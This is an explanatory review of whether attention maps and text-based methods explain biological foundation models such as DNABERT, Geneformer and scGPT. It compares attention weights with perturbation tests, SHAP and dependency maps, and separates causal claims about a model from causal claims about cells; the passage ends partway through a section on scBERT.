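# Do attention maps explain biological foundation models, and what do text-based explanations add?

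## How these models work and what a causal explanation would require

A biological foundation model is a large neural network trained first on broad unlabelled data, such as whole genomes or the gene activity of millions of cells, and then adapted to many narrower tasks. Biologists use these models to identify cell types, find the stretches of DNA that switch genes on, or predict what happens when a gene is shut off. Most are transformers, the architecture behind language models. Transformers compute tables of numbers called attention weights as they process data, and researchers often display these tables as explanations. They interpret a bright square for a pair of genes as a sign that the model has linked them, and sometimes as a sign that one gene controls the other. Newer methods instead connect the models to written language through gene descriptions, standard vocabularies or generated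 text.

### Turning DNA and cells into tokens

A transformer's designers cut the data into units called tokens, and the model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. DNA is already a string of four letters, so the main decision is where to cut it. *Transformer models in genomics* (Farooq, Atito and colleagues, 2026) reviews the usual choices. DNABERT, an early DNA model, slides a six-letter window along the string one letter at a time, and each position yields one of 4,096 possible tokens. The Nucleotide Transformer cuts the string into non-overlapping six-letter blocks. DNABERT-2 builds its vocabulary from the data, repeatedly merging the most frequent neighbouring pieces until common patterns become single tokens.

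In pretraining, the model receives a sequence with some tokens hidden (about 15% of them in DNABERT) and guesses each one. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve the guesses, without needing labelled data. Hidden letters are easiest to guess where DNA is most regular, for instance in the short motifs to which regulatory proteins bind, so those regularities end up in the embeddings. The way the sequence is cut into tokens can also affect the embeddings. Neighbouring tokens in DNABERT share five of their six letters, so a visible neighbour can reveal most of a hidden token, and a strong attention weight between the two may reflect only this overlap rather than any biology.

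Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the RNA molecules from each gene in each cell, producing a large table with a row per cell and a column per gene. The genes in this table have no natural order, so the designers of a single-cell transformer have to decide what its input sequence represents.

scGPT, which Cui, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *scGPT* after training it on 33 million human cells, makes each gene a token and attaches an expression value to it. Raw counts depend heavily on how deeply a laboratory sequenced the sample, so the model receives bins instead. Within each cell, the expressed genes fall into groups of equal size from lowest to highest, and the top bin always holds that cell's most active genes. The embedding for a gene is the sum of one vector for its identity, one for its bin and one for any experimental condition. Training hides the values of some genes and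 minimises the average squared error of the guesses,

$$L=\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{j\in U}(\hat{x}_j-x_j)^2,$$

where $U$ is the set of hidden genes, $x_j$ the true bin of gene $j$ and $\hat{x}_j$ the model's guess. While it guesses, a hidden gene can draw information only from the visible positions and from itself. The attention weight between two different hidden genes is therefore zero because the designers made it so.

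Geneformer represents each cell as a ranked list of genes, without their expression values. *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions* (Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes how the method divides each gene's expression by its typical non-zero level across the whole training collection, then sorts the genes in the cell from highest to lowest. Suppose a housekeeping gene, one that nearly every cell needs, is usually at 100 and is now at 110, while a regulator usually at 2 is now at 6. The scaled values are 1.1 and 3, so the regulator ranks first. During training, 15% of the genes are hidden, and the model has to predict which of 20,271 genes belongs in each gap. The latest version was trained on about 104 million cells. *Single-Cell Whole-Transcriptome Detection Expands the Observable RNA Space for AI Virtual-Cell Models* notes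 that ranking plays down absolute abundance, zero expression and effects that depend on dose.

Critics have asked whether such models predict missing genes any better than a trivial rule, such as always naming the gene that most often occupies a given rank. Chen and colleagues tested this with a Geneformer trained on a tenth of the data, and it clearly beat the rule on cells that were not in its training data. The model's predictions therefore do draw on the other genes in the cell, but this result doesn't establish whether those genes are informative because they regulate the missing one.

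### What an attention weight is

Every layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which run in parallel. Each head performs the calculation

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

$$Q=XW^{Q},\quad K=XW^{K},\quad V=XW^{V}.$$

Here $X$ is a table of the tokens' current embeddings, one per row. Multiplying $X$ by the tables $W^{Q}$, $W^{K}$ and $W^{V}$, which are learned in training, gives each token a query, a key and a value, each a shorter list of numbers. The product $QK^{\top}$ (the $\top$ means that the rows and columns of $K$ are swapped) compares every query with every key and gives one score for each pair of tokens. Dividing the scores by the square root of $d_k$, the length of a key, keeps them from growing so large that training stalls. Softmax exponentiates each score and divides the result by the total for its row,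 so each row becomes a set of positive shares that add up to one. These shares are the attention weights, $a_{ij}$, and the table of them is the attention map. Token $i$ then receives $\sum_j a_{ij}v_j$, the sum of the values weighted by its shares.

A heat map shows the weights $a_{ij}$ but not the value vectors $v_j$, which also determine how much each token contributes. Suppose a cell has only two tokens, gene A and gene B, and one head is updating B. The scores are 2.2 for A and 0 for B, which softmax turns into weights of 0.9 and 0.1. On a heat map, B appears to draw almost entirely on A. Now let A's value vector be $(0.1,\,0.1)$ and B's be $(4,\,-3)$. A contributes $0.9\times(0.1,\,0.1)=(0.09,\,0.09)$, a vector of length about 0.13. B contributes $0.1\times(4,\,-3)=(0.4,\,-0.3)$, which has length 0.5 and is almost four times as long, even though B has only a tenth of the attention.

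Multiplying each weight by the length of its value vector is the obvious fix, but it can also fail. Suppose the rest of the model computes its output as three times the first number plus four times the second. B's contribution is then $1.2-1.2=0$, and A's is $0.27+0.36=0.63$, so A accounts for the entire effect. Which token matters depends on how later steps use the result, which the attention map does not show. *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues, 2026) objects to attention in single-cell work on these grounds, because the weights do not refer to any particular output and cover only one step of a longer computation.

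Information also flows by routes that the attention map omits. The model adds the output of each attention step to the token's existing embedding, so the token's own content passes straight through. This running sum is called the residual stream. A feed-forward layer, a small network that transforms each token separately, can then amplify, suppress or recombine the attention output. Because the model stacks these layers, by the tenth layer the vector at gene A's position contains information from many other genes, and a large attention weight on that position is no longer a weight on gene A alone.

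These models also produce a very large number of attention weights. The original Geneformer had 6 layers with 4 heads each, according to *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models*. The largest version that Chen and colleagues trained has 18 layers with 18 heads each, or 324 heads in all, and accepts up to 4,096 tokens. For a cell that uses all 4,096 tokens, each head computes almost 17 million weights, which makes about 5.4 billion across all heads. Any heat map in a published figure therefore shows only weights that someone chose to select or average.

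### Two causal questions

A reader who sees a bright square in an attention map between a transcription factor (a protein that binds DNA and raises or lowers the activity of genes) and another gene might conclude that the model's prediction depends on the transcription factor, or that the transcription factor controls the other gene in the living cell. Both are causal claims, the first about the model and the second about the cell.

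The first claim is about a computer program, so anyone can test it by changing the program or its input, for example by switching off an attention head or removing the gene from the input, and checking whether the output changes. An explanation is faithful if it correctly identifies what changes the output. The second claim is about a cell, and testing it requires changing the cell.

Whether an explanation is faithful to the model and whether it is true of the biology are separate questions. A model may label a cell as a T cell because of a marker gene, one whose activity reliably accompanies that cell type. An explanation that cites the marker would be faithful to the model, but silencing the gene in a real T cell might not change the cell's type. Conversely, an attention map may pair a real regulator with its real target even though the prediction runs through the residual stream and doesn't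 use the pairing. Probes, which are small classifiers trained on frozen embeddings, have a related weakness because they can detect information that the model doesn't use. Farooq and colleagues state that a computational attribution, however faithful to the model, is a hypothesis about biology and that only experiments can supply the evidence for it.

### The dispute over attention in language processing

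Language researchers debated whether attention explains a model's predictions in 2019, before most of these biological models existed. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) ran two kinds of test on neural networks that classify text or answer questions about it. They first compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. Gradients measure how sharply the output responds to a small change in the word's embedding, and leave-one-out scores measure how far the output moves when the word is removed. If attention explains the prediction, the rankings should roughly agree. They then replaced the trained model's attention weights and left the rest of the model unchanged. They either shuffled the weights or searched for the most different set that left the prediction almost unchanged. They reasoned that if two very different sets of weights give the same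 prediction, it is hard to present either set as the reason for it.

Attention did badly on both tests. It did not correlate consistently with the other two measures, and it was easy to find alternative weights that barely changed the output. A later review, *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), describes both results as largely negative for attention.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), Serrano and Smith set a classifier's attention weights to zero, largest first, and counted how many they had to remove before its decision changed. They often had to remove a great many, but usually fewer if the order took gradients into account. Large weights carried some information about importance, but they were an unreliable guide to which words had determined the decision.

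Within months, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had computed a separate set of adversarial weights for each example. Such an unconstrained search can find weights that no trained model would produce. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole models to reach similar predictions with different attention, and checked how much the weights vary between training runs that differ only in their random seed. They also replaced the learned weights with uniform ones, because a task that the model performs equally well with uniform weights cannot reveal much about attention. When a simpler model had to rely on the adversarial weights, it performed worse than with the original ones. In their view, the earlier work had not ruled out attention as an explanation, and an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one.

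That objection is fair, but whoever publishes a heat map still has to show that it is faithful. No paper in this exchange showed that attention weights are faithful in general. The weights may be informative for one model and task and useless for another, so they have to be tested on the specific model and output being explained. The original experiments also used mostly small recurrent networks with a single attention layer, so their numbers do not carry over to an 18-layer transformer. If anything, the deeper model has more steps between weight and output, so its weights could be a less reliable guide to what produced the output.

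In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) studied only tasks where attention correlates well with importance, and measured in human studies whether displaying attention increases people's trust in a model and reliance on it. They concluded that attention was unsuitable as an explanation even for these tasks. Trust is a poor measure of faithfulness, since people can trust a wrong explanation, but the result weakens the argument that heat maps at least help the user.

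### Why co-expression cannot settle causation

The second causal question would remain even if every attention map were faithful. Suppose a regulator R raises the activity of two targets, S and T, which have no effect on each other. Let R vary across cells with variance 1, and let each target equal R plus independent noise of variance 0.25. The correlation between R and either target is 0.89, and the correlation between S and T is 0.80. S and T are strongly co-expressed, meaning they rise and fall together, although neither affects the other.

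When S is hidden, a model has to predict its activity from the other genes. If R is also hidden, or the sequencing has missed it, the best linear prediction is 0.8 times the activity of T, with each gene's activity measured from its average. A good model will therefore use T, and a faithful explanation of that model will correctly highlight T. A biologist would be wrong to infer from this explanation that T affects S.

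In another cell type, S might drive R and R might drive T. With suitable strengths, this chain gives exactly the same three correlations as the first arrangement, and if the activities follow a normal distribution, the entire statistical pattern is identical. More cells of the same kind, even a hundred million, would not distinguish the two arrangements. An intervention that artificially lowers S would, because R and T would stay the same in the first arrangement but fall in the chain.

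scGPT was pretrained on 33 million healthy cells that nobody had perturbed for the purpose. Cui and colleagues write that predicting masked values in fine-tuning helps the model encode co-expression, and they suggest perturbation and time-course data as a future way to learn causal relationships. The attention weight from gene A to gene B generally differs from the weight from B to A because queries and keys come from different tables of numbers, which training adjusted to improve the model's guesses. Nothing in that training ties the direction of a weight to the direction of regulation, although Cui and colleagues read a column of the attention map as a gene's influence on the others.

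### Experiments, reference lists and scores

CRISPR, a technique that directs a protein to a chosen place in the genome, now lets researchers intervene on cells at scale. In a CRISPR interference (CRISPRi) screen, researchers lower the activity of chosen genes, one at a time, and measure the effect on the others. Perturb-seq combines CRISPR perturbations with single-cell RNA sequencing. *LLM4Cell* (Dip, Zafor and colleagues, 2025), a survey of language models and agents for single-cell biology, lists a 2022 Perturb-seq screen with about 2.5 million cells and more than 2,000 perturbations. Such a screen measures the total effect of a gene. If gene R drives gene S and S drives another gene, lowering R changes both, and the screen alone does not separate the direct link from the indirect one.

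A cheaper check compares a model's proposed links with links already in the literature. A common reference is TRRUST, a list of human and mouse transcription factors and their targets. Its curators found the pairs by text mining published papers, then checked them by hand. A pair on the list has some published support, but a missing pair may be either false or just unstudied, and obscure genes have been studied far less than famous ones.

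To compare a model with such a reference, researchers usually turn attention or correlation into an edge score, a number for each pair of genes, and calculate the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen true link scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. When true links are rare, a method can have a high AUROC even if its top-ranked links are false. For example, if a regulator has 20 real targets among 10,000 genes and the edge score ranks all 20 directly behind 998 non-targets, each real target outranks 8,982 of the 9,980 non-targets, and the AUROC is 0.90. A biologist working down that list would still test 998 non-targets before reaching the first real target.

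Text-based explanations draw on ontologies, which are curated vocabularies whose terms are linked by defined relations. The Gene Ontology covers what genes' products do and where in the cell they do it. It records, for example, that T cell activation is a kind of lymphocyte activation. The Cell Ontology organizes cell types in the same way. Two genes may share a Gene Ontology term because their products work in the same process, or merely because both products are found in the nucleus. In either case, the shared term does not establish whether one gene acts on the other.

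### The claim of the LLM4Cell survey

Dip and colleagues sort 58 models into five families and rate them on ten dimensions, including explainability. They write that most foundation models still rely on attention visualisation, which gives limited causal transparency. They say text bridges (methods that tie gene or cell embeddings to written descriptions or ontology terms) improve interpretability, and agents (language models that plan steps and call tools or databases) improve it further by reasoning in ordinary language and explaining the tools they use.

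The survey does not distinguish the two causal questions that "causal transparency" could refer to, but its claim about attention fits everything above on either reading. The claim about text is harder to assess because Dip and colleagues use a different standard for each method, faulting attention for showing too little about causes but crediting text with making models easier to interpret. A sentence about T cell activation could misreport what caused the model's output, or describe co-expression as if it were regulation, even though it is easier to read than a heat map.

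Each score reflects published evidence of performance or a design that explicitly aims at the quality being scored, not a test of the model's explanations. A model can therefore earn credit for explainability because its makers designed it to be explainable. Dip and colleagues acknowledge that the rubric captures qualitative trends and is not a standardised ranking. Their comparison table gives one total per model (6 for scGPT and for Geneformer, 5 for the text bridge scELMo), so it does not show how much explainability contributed. They give agents the highest marks for explainability but note that the field has no standard way to evaluate whether an agent's reasoning is faithful.

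## Attention maps over DNA, and mutation tests as an alternative

DNA is useful for testing attention maps because public databases already list the motifs, or short recurring patterns of letters, to which many regulatory proteins bind. If a model predicts well where a protein binds, an explanation of its predictions should usually point to that protein's motif.

### How DNABERT turns attention into motifs

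Ji and colleagues released DNABERT in 2021 with a tool that converts its attention weights into motifs. The user first fine-tunes the model, training it further on labelled examples, to answer a yes-or-no question such as whether a protein binds a sequence. DNABERT puts a classification token in front of every sequence, and a small output layer computes the answer from this token's last embedding. The tool therefore uses only the classification token's row of each attention map in the last attention layer. This row contains the weights the token gives to the rest of the sequence, and the tool sums these rows across the heads.

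The tool then converts token scores into letter scores. DNABERT's six-letter tokens overlap, so a letter away from the ends of the sequence belongs to six tokens, and its score is the average of their weights. If one token has a weight of 0.12 and its neighbours have weights of zero, each of its six letters gets 0.02. The map shows a plateau six letters wide, even if the model responded to only one of those letters.

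Next, the tool looks for unbroken runs of high-scoring letters, tests whether each run is more common in the positive sequences than in the negative ones, and merges similar runs into a motif. The result is a table of how often each letter occurs at each position, which researchers can compare with a database.

A match with a known motif is weaker evidence about the model than it looks. The enrichment test compares the sequences themselves, so it will favour a real binding motif even if the attention weights only roughly marked its location. The tool also takes its weights from the last of DNABERT's 12 layers, where each token's embedding already contains information from the rest of the sequence.

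### Specialised heads in *E. coli*

Clauwaert, Menschaert and Waegeman (2021) made a more detailed case for attention in *Explainability in transformer models for functional genomics*. They trained a transformer to find transcription start sites, the positions where a cell begins copying a gene into RNA, in the bacterium *E. coli*. The model is not strictly a foundation model, because they trained it directly on labelled start sites. It has six layers of six attention heads, and for every position in the genome each head spreads its weights over a window of 512 letters. An extra filter lets each position's query, key and value draw on seven neighbouring letters, so a head can respond to a short motif.

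Clauwaert and colleagues averaged each head's weights over 18,295 random positions and found that most heads put their weight at a few fixed distances from the candidate start site. For each head, they took the distance with the highest average weight, collected the 50 sequences that scored highest there, and looked for a shared pattern. Two heads in the second layer gave high weights roughly 6 to 12 letters before the start site, where the shared pattern resembled TATAAT. Another gave high weights about 35 letters before it, where the pattern was like TTGACA. Sigma-70, the main protein that guides *E. coli*'s transcription machinery to genes, recognises these two sequences at those two distances, and a match on both sequence and distance is unlikely to be chance.

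The other matches are less convincing. One head in the last layer concentrates on the position 82 letters before the start site, for which there are at least three candidate proteins in the literature. Many heads matched nothing known. *E. coli* has more than 250 potential transcription factors, so a researcher who compares 36 heads with all of them will find some partial matches by luck. The abstract's claim that most heads specialise in identifying transcription factors goes well beyond the handful of heads discussed in the paper.

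To connect the heads with the model's output, the team correlated attention weights with the predicted probability of a start site and compared the weights for the 500 highest and 500 lowest predictions. In heads tuned to the sigma-factor sites, the weights differed strongly between the two groups. But this difference would appear even if the prediction did not depend on those heads, because the weights and the prediction both depend on the same DNA letters. The team did not test this by switching off heads. They acknowledged the dispute over attention in language processing and wrote that researchers have to check specialisation case by case.

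Having recognisable attention heads also did not make the model reliable. Its AUROC was 0.976, but start sites are so rare that most of its positive predictions were false.

### Where attention maps fell short in 2026

In *Interpretable prediction of DNA replication origins in S. cerevisiae*, Piroozeh, Akerman and colleagues (2026) applied DNABERT's own tool to a harder case, replication origins in yeast, which are the places where a cell starts to copy its DNA. Yeast origins contain the ACS, a well-known motif of 11 letters, mostly T and A. The motif alone doesn't make an origin, since the yeast genome has over 12,000 matches to it and only about 500 working origins. The team fine-tuned DNABERT and its successor DNABERT-2 to tell 325 confirmed origins from an equal number of random stretches of the genome, each 500 letters long.

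The built-in tool recovered only fragments that partly resembled the ACS, and their lengths and statistical support were unstable. Piroozeh and colleagues traced this to the tool's search for unbroken runs of high attention. The model's attention rose sharply at a few points inside an origin but did not stay high across the whole motif, so the tool missed large parts of it. They replaced the search with a looser pipeline that takes up to four attention peaks per sequence, cuts out 20 letters around each, and passes the fragments to MEME, an older program that aligns sequences and infers a shared motif without a neural network. MEME returned a pattern very close to the ACS.

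This shows that DNABERT's attention peaks often lie near the right motif. The paper doesn't compare this result with running MEME on randomly chosen fragments or on whole origins, most of which contain an ACS match anyway, so it is harder to tell how much the attention contributed. The closest thing to a control is that high-attention fragments from correctly rejected sequences produced no significant motif.

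The team then made the task harder by choosing negative sequences that also contain an ACS match of similar strength. DNABERT's accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.72. MEME now found a pattern of alternating A and T in the training sequences but nothing significant in the smaller test set, so the attention maps did little to explain how the model still reached that accuracy.

The approach failed with DNABERT-2. The two models have the same number of layers and nearly equal accuracy on both tasks, but DNABERT-2 splits DNA into non-overlapping pieces of varying length. Its heat maps had a bright diagonal, meaning that tokens drew mostly on themselves and their neighbours, and one bright column at the end-of-sequence marker, but no clear peaks to cut out. The way a model splits DNA can apparently affect whether its attention maps are readable, even when models are about equally accurate.

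So the researchers changed the input instead. When they removed the ACS from origins, DNABERT-2 changed its prediction for only 10% of the sequences it had classified as origins, and its AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.77. When they shuffled the order of the tokens, the model still classified every correctly identified origin as an origin, but false positives rose from 21 to 39. With these simple tests, the researchers answered questions about the model that its heat maps had left open. DNABERT-2 apparently recognises clear origins by which tokens they contain, mostly ones rich in A and T, and uses token order mainly in doubtful cases.

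In *Decoding promoter activity from DNA sequence using pre-trained language models*, a study from the same month, Jung (2026) fine-tuned DNABERT-2 on about 700 synthetic fruit fly promoters with measured activity. Promoters are the stretches of DNA where transcription begins. Jung interpreted the model with SHAP instead of attention maps, because the attention patterns across its many layers and heads were hard to connect with any regulatory element. SHAP takes the difference between the model's output for one sequence and its average output for background sequences, and divides it among the sequence's tokens. It usually estimates each token's share by replacing tokens in many combinations and recording how the output changes.

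The highest SHAP scores fell on known promoter motifs such as the TATA box. When the experimenters had destroyed a promoter's TATA box, the score at that position dropped, as did the positive scores elsewhere. This agreement is encouraging and gives a practical reason to prefer SHAP, but the study did not run attention and SHAP through the same test, so it does not show how much better SHAP is. Jung also warns that SHAP values describe the model and do not prove that a sequence element causes promoter activity. The analysed model had seen repeat measurements of many test promoters during training. On entirely new promoters, a retrained version explained about 64% of the variance in activity, compared with 61% for a simple convolutional network, which slides small pattern detectors along the sequence.

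### Changing one base and watching the others

The yeast and promoter studies both eventually altered the input. The most direct way to do this in DNA is in silico mutagenesis, which means replacing one base (one letter of the sequence) with another, running the model again, and recording how the prediction changes. Any change must come from the substitution, because nothing else was different.

Tomaz da Silva, Karollus and colleagues (2025), in *Nucleotide dependency analysis of genomic language models detects functional elements*, use this idea to build a map that looks much like an attention map, with a number for every pair of positions. They need no labelled task. A DNA language model already assigns a probability to each of the four letters at every position, so they change the base at position $i$ and record what happens to the predicted letters at position $j$. For a sequence $x$,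 the dependency is

$$e_{ij}=\max_{b\neq x_i,\;k}\left|\log_2\frac{\mathrm{odds}(n_j=k\mid x\text{ with }b\text{ at }i)}{\mathrm{odds}(n_j=k\mid x)}\right|.$$

Here the odds of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$. The index $b$ runs over the three possible replacements at position $i$, and $k$ over the four letters the model might predict at position $j$, so each pair of positions yields 12 ratios. The map keeps the ratio that shows the largest change, whether an increase or a decrease. Mapping a stretch of 1,000 bases takes 3,001 runs of the model, one for the original sequence and three for each position.

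Their main example is the gene for a yeast arginine tRNA, a small RNA molecule that carries an amino acid to the cell's protein-making machinery. The molecule folds into four arms, each held together by pairs of matching letters, A with T (U in the RNA itself) and G with C. The T at position 1 of the gene pairs with the A at position 72. Tomaz da Silva and colleagues changed that T to each of the other letters. Changing it to an A caused the largest shift, which was in the odds the model gave for a T at position 72, the letter that would restore the pair.

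As an invented example, suppose the model at first gives position 72 a probability of 0.97 for A and 0.01 for T. After the change at position 1, it gives 0.35 for A and 0.60 for T. The odds of T rise from 0.0101 to 1.5, a ratio of about 149, which is 7.2 as a base-2 logarithm. The odds of A fall from 32.3 to 0.54, which is −5.9 on the same scale. If no other letter or replacement produces a larger shift, the map's value for this pair is 7.2. In the real map, all four arms appear as short lines of high values, because the first letter of an arm depends on the last, the second on the second to last, and so on. The map also marks a contact between two loops that exists only in the folded three-dimensional molecule. The model had no special training on tRNAs.

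Because the dependency is calculated from odds ratios, a bright square on such a map means a large relative change in the odds, which can be a small change in the predicted probability. If a letter's probability goes from 0.0001 to 0.01, the dependency is 6.7, almost as high as in the example above, although the model still gives the letter only a 1% probability.

### How the maps did in tests

The closest test against real mutations used data from other researchers, who had changed nine human promoters letter by letter and measured gene expression. For each of the 8,635 variants, Tomaz da Silva and colleagues averaged the dependencies over all the other positions to get an influence score. This score correlated with the size of the measured effect better than the model's probability for the mutated letter or conservation scores, which measure how well evolution has preserved each position.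 It did as well as Borzoi, a large model trained on measured gene activity. On a database of disease-causing variants outside protein-coding sequence, the influence score again did better than the model's probabilities, but not better than the conservation scores.

Binding sites appear in the maps as solid blocks along the diagonal, because a mutation anywhere in a motif changes the model's predictions for the rest of it. A long run of A's has no such block, because the model predicts each A confidently and one substitution hardly affects its predictions for the others. The team scored every six-letter window by the lower quartile of its dependencies, so a window scores well only if most of its dependencies are high. This score found the bases in the binding sites of 68 yeast transcription factors about as well as a scan with the factors' known motifs, even though those motifs had helped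 to define the correct answers.

In RNA, the maps identified the paired letters in 172 yeast tRNAs almost perfectly. With a model trained on RNA sequences, the AUROC for paired letters was typically above 0.9 across most of nine RNA families, although programs built for this purpose did better. For unusual contacts outside the standard pairs, the maps reached an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.64 for a version of the same model fine-tuned to predict standard pairs. The team also picked out four previously undescribed structures in *E. coli* and found support for them in a chemical experiment on living cells that detects unpaired letters.

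The paper compares dependency maps with gradients and with a variant that hides the base at position $i$ instead of replacing it. Substitution did better than both on the yeast tRNAs. The paper did not test attention weights, so it does not establish that dependency maps are better than attention maps. The reasons to prefer dependency maps are that every entry comes from an actual change to the input and that the maps did well when checked against known biology.

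### Causal about the model, not automatically about the genome

A dependency is a causal fact about the model. In a real yeast cell, changing position 1 of the tRNA gene leaves the A at position 72 unchanged, so the two letters no longer pair. The model shifts its prediction because the genomes in its training data mostly contain matching letters at such positions. Over millions of years, a change on one side of an arm often survived only with a matching change on the other. A biologist needs this evolutionary argument or an experiment to conclude from the dependency that the two letters touch.

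Other dependencies have no such argument to support them. When Tomaz da Silva and colleagues inserted artificial repeats into sequences, the maps linked each letter in one copy to the matching letter in the other. The model had learned that once a stretch of DNA starts to repeat, it tends to keep repeating. That helps it predict letters, but it doesn't mean that either copy has a function in the cell.

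The maps also vary between models, even when the biology is the same. The Nucleotide Transformer's maps have six-by-six squares along the diagonal that look like binding sites but come from its six-letter tokens. Models trained only on human DNA did not meaningfully learn the structure of human tRNAs, while models trained on many species learned at least part of it, including some trained without human DNA. A blank area in a map may therefore mean only that the model has not learned the relationship.

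Natural DNA also reflects how often each kind of mutation arises, whether or not it matters to the organism. Ye, Benegas and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting genome-wide functional constraints with GPN-Star*, correct for this in their DNA model by comparing its prediction for each variant with a background rate. They estimate that rate from sites where natural selection seems to have had little influence. A dependency map without such a correction may mix how often mutations arise with how much they matter to the organism.

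A further difficulty is that the mutated sequence may be unlike anything in the training data. If the model generalises badly to altered DNA, the test will correctly measure the model's behaviour but still mislead the biologist. In *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026) review models that predict regulatory activity from DNA and treat virtual mutations as a causal test of what a model has learned. Removing a motif tests whether it is necessary for the prediction, and inserting it into many random sequences tests whether it is sufficient by itself. They also note that attention maps for individual sequences are often noisy, and describe methods that pool them over many sequences.

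### An audit of explanation methods

*Position* (Zhou, Huang and Li, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) reports that most researchers do not check their explanations in any of these ways. It covers 3,575 papers from a database search on interpretable machine learning in genomics and related fields. A language model extracted what each paper did, and one author checked 100 of the papers by hand and agreed with 98% of the extracted answers. Researchers used a single explanation method in 86% of the papers. Nearly half relied on judging by eye whether the output made sense, and only 2.81%, or about 100 papers, tested an explanation in the laboratory. Most presented one to three successes and no failures.

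Zhou and colleagues then ran their own test. They fine-tuned three DNA models (DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and the third version of the Nucleotide Transformer) to predict the binding of five transcription factors, and applied five methods:

- In silico mutagenesis changes one letter at a time.
- LIME fits a simple model to the outputs for many altered copies of a sequence.
- Integrated gradients adds up the output's sensitivity to each letter along a path from a neutral input to the real one.
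- DeepLIFT passes the difference from a reference sequence back through the layers.
- The categorical Jacobian, a close relative of the nucleotide dependency map, measures how a change at one position alters the predicted letters at the others.

The methods disagreed. Across all positions in a sequence, the average rank correlation was below 0.4 for every pair of methods and slightly negative for one. Some of this disagreement may be harmless, since most letters in a sequence matter little and how they rank is mostly noise. The team therefore also compared the 20 top-ranked positions. The closest pair, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, had an overlap of 0.494 (shared positions divided by all positions on either list). That is about 13 of 20 positions in common, which is respectable, but every other pair had less overlap.

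The next test was whether the top-scoring stretch coincided with the known binding site. For the Nucleotide Transformer, the results depended heavily on the protein:

| Transcription factor | Why the authors chose it | Overlap with the known site |
|---|---|---|
| CTCF | Long, clear motif; an easy case | Median above 0.5 for every method |
| MAX | Also meant as an easy case | Medians of 0.2 to 0.4 |
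| GATA1 | Short motif of about six letters | Mostly 0.2 to 0.4; near zero for the Jacobian |
| SP1 | Binds in DNA rich in G and C | Close to zero for most sequences |
| TBP | Binds in DNA rich in A and T | Close to zero for most sequences |

The model was still right about 87% of the time for SP1 and 85% for TBP. All five methods may misreport what the model uses. Alternatively, the model may rely on the overall share of G and C, or of A and T, and not need the binding site. An explanation that ignores the site would then be faithful to the model but wrong about the biology. Zhou and colleagues suspect that this background composition is involved.

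Their faithfulness test was inconclusive. They masked letters in order of importance and measured how quickly the predicted probability of binding fell. In silico mutagenesis and integrated gradients did comparatively well on some proteins. But for SP1 and TBP, the average probability stayed close to 1 under every method, which suggests that the model kept predicting binding with much of the sequence masked. If so, no ranking of the letters could have scored well, and the result depends as much on how the model handles masked DNA as on the explanations.

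The audit supports general caution about explanations of DNA models, but it did not include raw attention weights, so it doesn't show whether attention would have done better or worse than the five methods tested. It is also a poor test of dependency maps, because the team averaged each position's links into one score to compare the Jacobian with the other methods. A base with a dependency of 7 on its partner and zero on 499 other positions would score 0.014, ranking below a base with a weak dependency of 0.1 on everything, which would score 0.1. An average can still be useful, as the influence score was on human promoters, but it discards the pairs and blocks that make a dependency map useful. The Jacobian, as the paper describes it, also concerns the model's predictions of letters, whereas the other four methods explain its prediction of binding, so the Jacobian was unlikely to win a test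 of what drives the binding prediction.

### Tracing relevance back through DNABERT-2

DNABERT-2's attention maps were unreadable in the yeast study, but another method can use the attention layers without treating their weights as the explanation. In *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations of the Transformer-based Genome Language Model DNABERT-2*, Kurth, Yanez Sarmiento and Renard (2026) adapted AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that can handle attention. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the score of a chosen output back through the network and divides it among the input tokens. AttnLRP does this through the whole computation, including the steps that an attention map omits.

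The team fine-tuned DNABERT-2 to recognise human promoters and fruit fly enhancers, which are stretches of DNA that raise gene activity. Replacing the top-ranked tokens lowered the prediction substantially, while replacing the lowest-ranked tokens changed it little, as should happen if the explanation is faithful. The drops were generally similar to or larger than those for a convolutional network explained with ordinary relevance propagation, but this comparison is loose because two different models may react differently to the same amount of damage.

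The method assigned much of the relevance to the classification token and to the end marker, which also appeared as a bright column of attention in the yeast study. These tokens do not represent DNA, so Kurth and colleagues removed them and rescaled the remaining scores. This makes the patterns visible but hides how much of the prediction the method did not assign to any stretch of sequence. That unassigned part grows with input length.

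Every motif that Kurth and colleagues extracted from the DNABERT-2 explanations matched one in a public database. In the human promoters, these were mainly stretches rich in G and C. The promoters in this dataset are 62% G and C, compared with 48% for the negative examples, so the model may be recognising real regulatory elements or just the difference in composition. The same uncertainty applies to SP1. Kurth and colleagues did not compare AttnLRP with raw attention on DNABERT-2. A Toronto group made a similar comparison on the original DNABERT in 2023, using an older form of relevance propagation.

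## Gene networks read from attention in scBERT, Geneformer and scGPT

The tokens in a single-cell transformer are genes, so an attention map can be written as a table with one number for every pair of genes. A gene regulatory network, the set of directed links by which some genes' products raise or lower the expression of others, can be written the same way. A review from July 2026, *Advancing bioinformatics with language models*, still describes Geneformer and scGPT as using attention matrices to infer regulatory relationships. The claims in the original papers were rather different, and only scGPT's developers used attention to pick out the targets of a particular regulator.

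### scBERT's top genes

Yang and colleagues published scBERT in 2022 as a tool for labelling cell types. To see which genes mattered for a label, they averaged the attention maps over all heads and layers and added up each column, which gives the total attention a gene receives from all the others. They then compared these totals between cell types to list the top-attention genes for each type. The lists for pancreas cells contained known marker genes and others that the team proposed as new markers.

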